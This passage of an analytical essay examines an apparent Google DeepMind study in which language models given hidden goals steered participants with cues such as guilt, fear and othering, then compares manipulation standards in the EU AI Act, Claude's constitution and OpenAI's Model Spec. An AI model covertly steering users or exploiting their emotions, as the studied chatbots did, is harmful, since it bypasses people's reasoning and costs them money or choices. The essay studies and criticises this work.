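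Making someone feel guilty about a real wrong therefore counts as a cue, although frightening them with an accurate warning does not. The count of cues is meant to measure process harm, but for at least five of the eight cues it can include remarks that don't harm anyone's reasoning.

### How well the judge recognised the cues

A language model judged every reply in the policy studies. The team first tested this judge on clear examples that two to five professors had labelled, and it reached a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938. The team then made a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and had two people label each one. On this set, precision fell to 0.699 and accuracy to 0.573.

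In a small further check on the harder material, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and ordinary annotators. The team takes this to suggest that the judge had learned a more stable idea of the cues than the ordinary annotators had. That may be right, but an alpha of 0.15 is only slightly better than chance.

The scores on clear examples imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless replies. At that error rate, roughly half of the 8.8% of replies it flagged in the non-explicit group would be false alarms. The true error rate was probably lower, because the judge flagged only 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model had no side to argue for.

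### What changed people's minds

The percentages below come from the team's published counts and odds ratios. "Changed sides" applies to people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards. "Strengthened" applies to everyone else and means they moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
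| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial of the supplement | 11% | 10% | 10% |

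In policy and finance, talking to the model changed more minds than reading the cards. In health, only explicit steering got more people to change sides than the cards did, and the model without instructions to manipulate strengthened fewer views than the cards. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The team suspects that safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

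The evaluation compares the three subjects by odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who show it divided by the number who don't, and the ratio divides these odds by those in the control group, so 1 means no difference. Under explicit steering, a larger share of people strengthened their view in health than in finance, yet the ratio was only 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. The finance cards shown to the control group, written as analysts' opinions, had little effect, while the health cards, written as reviews by other users, worked about as well as the chatbot. The team acknowledges that differences between the cards may explain part of the gap.

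The comparison between countries has a similar weakness. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 tests, but these tests pooled the people who talked to the model with those who read cards. The Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions or give up a bonus whether or not they talked to the model.

### Why more cues did not mean more influence

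In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The share of people who changed sides was 49% under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explicit steering had a clear advantage on some measures in finance and health, but the judge marked only the policy conversations, so the number of cues in the finance and health conversations is unknown.

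People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were also less likely to shift toward the model's position, while othering and doubt about other sources were associated with more movement toward it. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for multiple comparisons, and the team revised them after finding an error in its data filtering.

One explanation is that appeals to fear and guilt are easy to notice and make people resist. Another is that a model with a goal may turn to guilt after its arguments have failed, so the cue may be a sign that the listener was already hard to persuade. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the difference between the groups shows the effect of the instructions. The correlations can't show the effect of individual cues, which weren't assigned at random.

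The cues may also be unnecessary for persuasion. The paper cites earlier experiments in which AI persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts. If facts account for most of the effect, adding guilt to a third of the replies may help little, or may take the place of a better argument. The measure is also crude, since it counts a mild "most people agree" and a cruel remark about someone's memory as one cue each.

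### What the outcome measure leaves out

Suppose two people's support for facial recognition rises from 40 to 75, one because they learned that it can help the police find missing children, and the other because they felt accused of not caring about those children. The outcome measure is the same for both, so the team calls it "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

Explicit steering got 18 more people in every 100 to change sides than the cards did, but the model may have persuaded many of them rationally, since they could ask it questions and get answers that suited them. It would help to add a fourth group, in which the model says openly which side it is on and gives only accurate and relevant reasons. If that changed as many minds as explicit steering did, the hidden goal and the cues probably added little.

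The count of cues has the opposite problem. The paper defines rational persuasion as having transparent goals, and the model's goal was hidden in both chatbot groups, so by that definition even a reply without any cue was not rational persuasion. More than 90% of the replies under non-explicit steering contained no cue, so they were not counted as manipulative even though they did not qualify as rational persuasion.

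### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. According to Radel-Cormann, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers putting an AI system on the market or using it when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
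2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it has the same conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm.

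In the EU AI Act's ban, the word "purposefully" seems to require an intention to manipulate, but "the aim or the effect" seems to cover unintended manipulation too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even without intent to manipulate. On that reading, it can cover a system that learned a manipulative technique in training. The Forum also describes the ban as aimed at influence that people don't notice. However, the Act's explanatory recitals also mention techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist, so the ban may also cover open manipulation.

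The third condition is hard to prove for any one person, because experiments like Google DeepMind's show only average effects.

The Commission approved draft guidelines on the ban in February 2025 without formally adopting them (DLA Piper, 2025). The final text, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), is dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines don't bind courts, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. They place lawful persuasion outside the ban and describe it as open and respectful of people's autonomy. Such persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it gives accurate and relevant information, explains the system's purpose and leaves people able to weigh what they are told. Manipulation, by contrast, mostly works covertly and often exploits weaknesses or biases.

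This leaves more room for emotion than some annotation schemes do. SafePersuasion labels every appeal to fear or guilt as manipulation, whereas under the guidelines a frightening but accurate health warning can be lawful persuasion. But under the guidelines, persuasion also has to be more open than ordinary salesmanship. If a shop's chatbot recommends a laptop for its battery life without mentioning that the shop earns more on that model, the recommendation doesn't quite fit the description of persuasion. It isn't illegal under Article 5 either, because buying a decent laptop causes no significant harm.

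Whether influence is illegal therefore depends largely on the harm condition. Google DeepMind's team deliberately used a lower threshold for harm in its evaluation, because it could not ethically cause participants significant harm and because, it argues, small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

### What developers tell their models

Developers also write rules for how their models should treat people. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The document also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

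This combines several of the philosophers' ideas. The oldest is that manipulation bypasses rational agency. The requirement that emotional appeals be accurate and relevant resembles Noggle's ideals for belief and emotion. In the disclosure test, covertness is only a warning sign. The test would not flag Janice's father, who was comfortable with what he was doing, though the rule about relevant emotion might apply to him.

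The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) doesn't define manipulation. One rule forbids the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and lists psychological manipulation as one form of steering. The others are concealing relevant facts, emphasising or leaving out certain viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics, so the rule also covers influence by omission.

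A separate OpenAI rule forbids content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. One of its examples is a letter to 32-year-old Black men that argues for abortion bans. The example includes no mention of falsehoods or appeals to fear. The model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, so the letter seems to be unacceptable because it is aimed at a particular group. El-Sayed and colleagues would disagree, because they think fitting good reasons to the listener can be part of rational persuasion. OpenAI describes the rule as a precaution while its models become more persuasive.

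OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and the update summaries mention no change to either rule.

### One message under six standards

Suppose a travel company's chatbot writes, "Only two places are left, and most people like you have booked." The table gives the likely verdicts in three situations. In the first, a beginner has asked how full the trip is and whether other beginners are going, and the answer is true. In the second, the message is also true, but the customer has said she panics about missing out, so the chatbot hides that the trip runs again next month. In the third, twelve places are left, as the chatbot's records show, and the customer books with her rent money.

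| Standard | Honest answer | True, but rushes an anxious customer | False, and costs her the rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Sayed and colleagues | Rational persuasion | Manipulation | Manipulation, by deception |
| DeepMind's list of cues | Perhaps a cue | Probably a cue | Probably a cue |
| DeepMind's outcome measure | Counts if it changes her choice | Counts if it changes her choice | Counts if it changes her choice |
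| Article 5 | Legal | Probably not banned | Possibly banned |
| Claude's constitution | Allowed | Manipulation | Deception |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden as a lie |

The standards differ most in the second situation. The message is unacceptable under both El-Sayed and colleagues' definition and Anthropic's rule because it exploits the customer's panic. Article 5 probably doesn't apply if she can afford the holiday, although consumer law might, since it forbids some misleading omissions. If her anxiety amounted to a disability, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could become relevant, but it too requires significant harm.

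The words "of its own" make the Model Spec unclear here. The chatbot conceals a relevant fact, which the document lists as a form of steering, but it does so to serve the company that deployed it. OpenAI also promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation, but it doesn't define the term, so a reader can't tell whether the promise covers the hidden trip.

DeepMind's two measures hardly distinguish the situations. The definition of false urgency covers stressing a limited supply and, despite its name, doesn't require the shortage to be false. A judge that reads the whole conversation would see that the beginner asked, and might not flag the honest answer. But it wouldn't see the booking records, so it would have no reason to treat the lie more severely than the truth.

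### The price of each error

Anyone who acts on these standards will sometimes miss manipulation and sometimes accuse an honest speaker. Which error is worse depends on what follows from the accusation. Let p be the probability that a message is manipulative, M the cost of missing it if it is, and A the cost of accusing its author if it isn't. Taking action is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)A, which means when

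p > A / (A + M)

Suppose the action is a small warning beside the message. If missing manipulation is four times as bad as showing an unnecessary warning, the threshold for showing one is a 20% chance of manipulation. If the action is to ban a seller from the platform, a wrongful ban might be nine times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 90%. A message with a 60% chance of being manipulative would justify the warning but not the ban.

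A wrong verdict under Article 5 can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and a broad ban would make companies afraid of ordinary advertising. These are good reasons for a strict condition on harm, but the condition lets a lot of manipulation through. If a chatbot rushed a million customers into wasting £10 each, they would lose £10 million in total, even though no single customer would have suffered significant harm. The Act does mention harm to groups, so a regulator might try to add the losses together.

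Developers can reasonably set a lower threshold for their own models, because training a chatbot not to guilt-trip users doesn't silence any person, and the chatbot can usually make the same point another way. El-Sayed and colleagues also argue for precaution because people review so few of these conversations, and because influence can build up over long exchanges in steps too small to notice.

Too much caution can also harm users. A medical chatbot that avoided every appeal to fear might fail to get someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. In an example from OpenAI, a father of two who leans towards one candidate asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI's rules prohibit both refusing to help and tailoring an argument to him. The approved answer gives him information on the subjects he cares about and the general case for the other candidate.

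That compromise also gives honest users a less helpful answer, because the model can't distinguish them from impostors who would type the same words. The man asked for the argument himself, and a friend who knew him would naturally talk about his daughters' future. The document's reason for withholding the argument is that someone else could pose as him to get material for manipulating him.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but makes an exception where errors are so serious that people need to be able to predict and check what the model will do. By that reasoning, a law with heavy fines needs a narrow and predictable test, while a chatbot can weigh each case. A chatbot needs that judgement to answer the beginner who asked how full the trip was. If it had learned never to mention scarcity, it might avoid her question, and she could lose the place she wanted.
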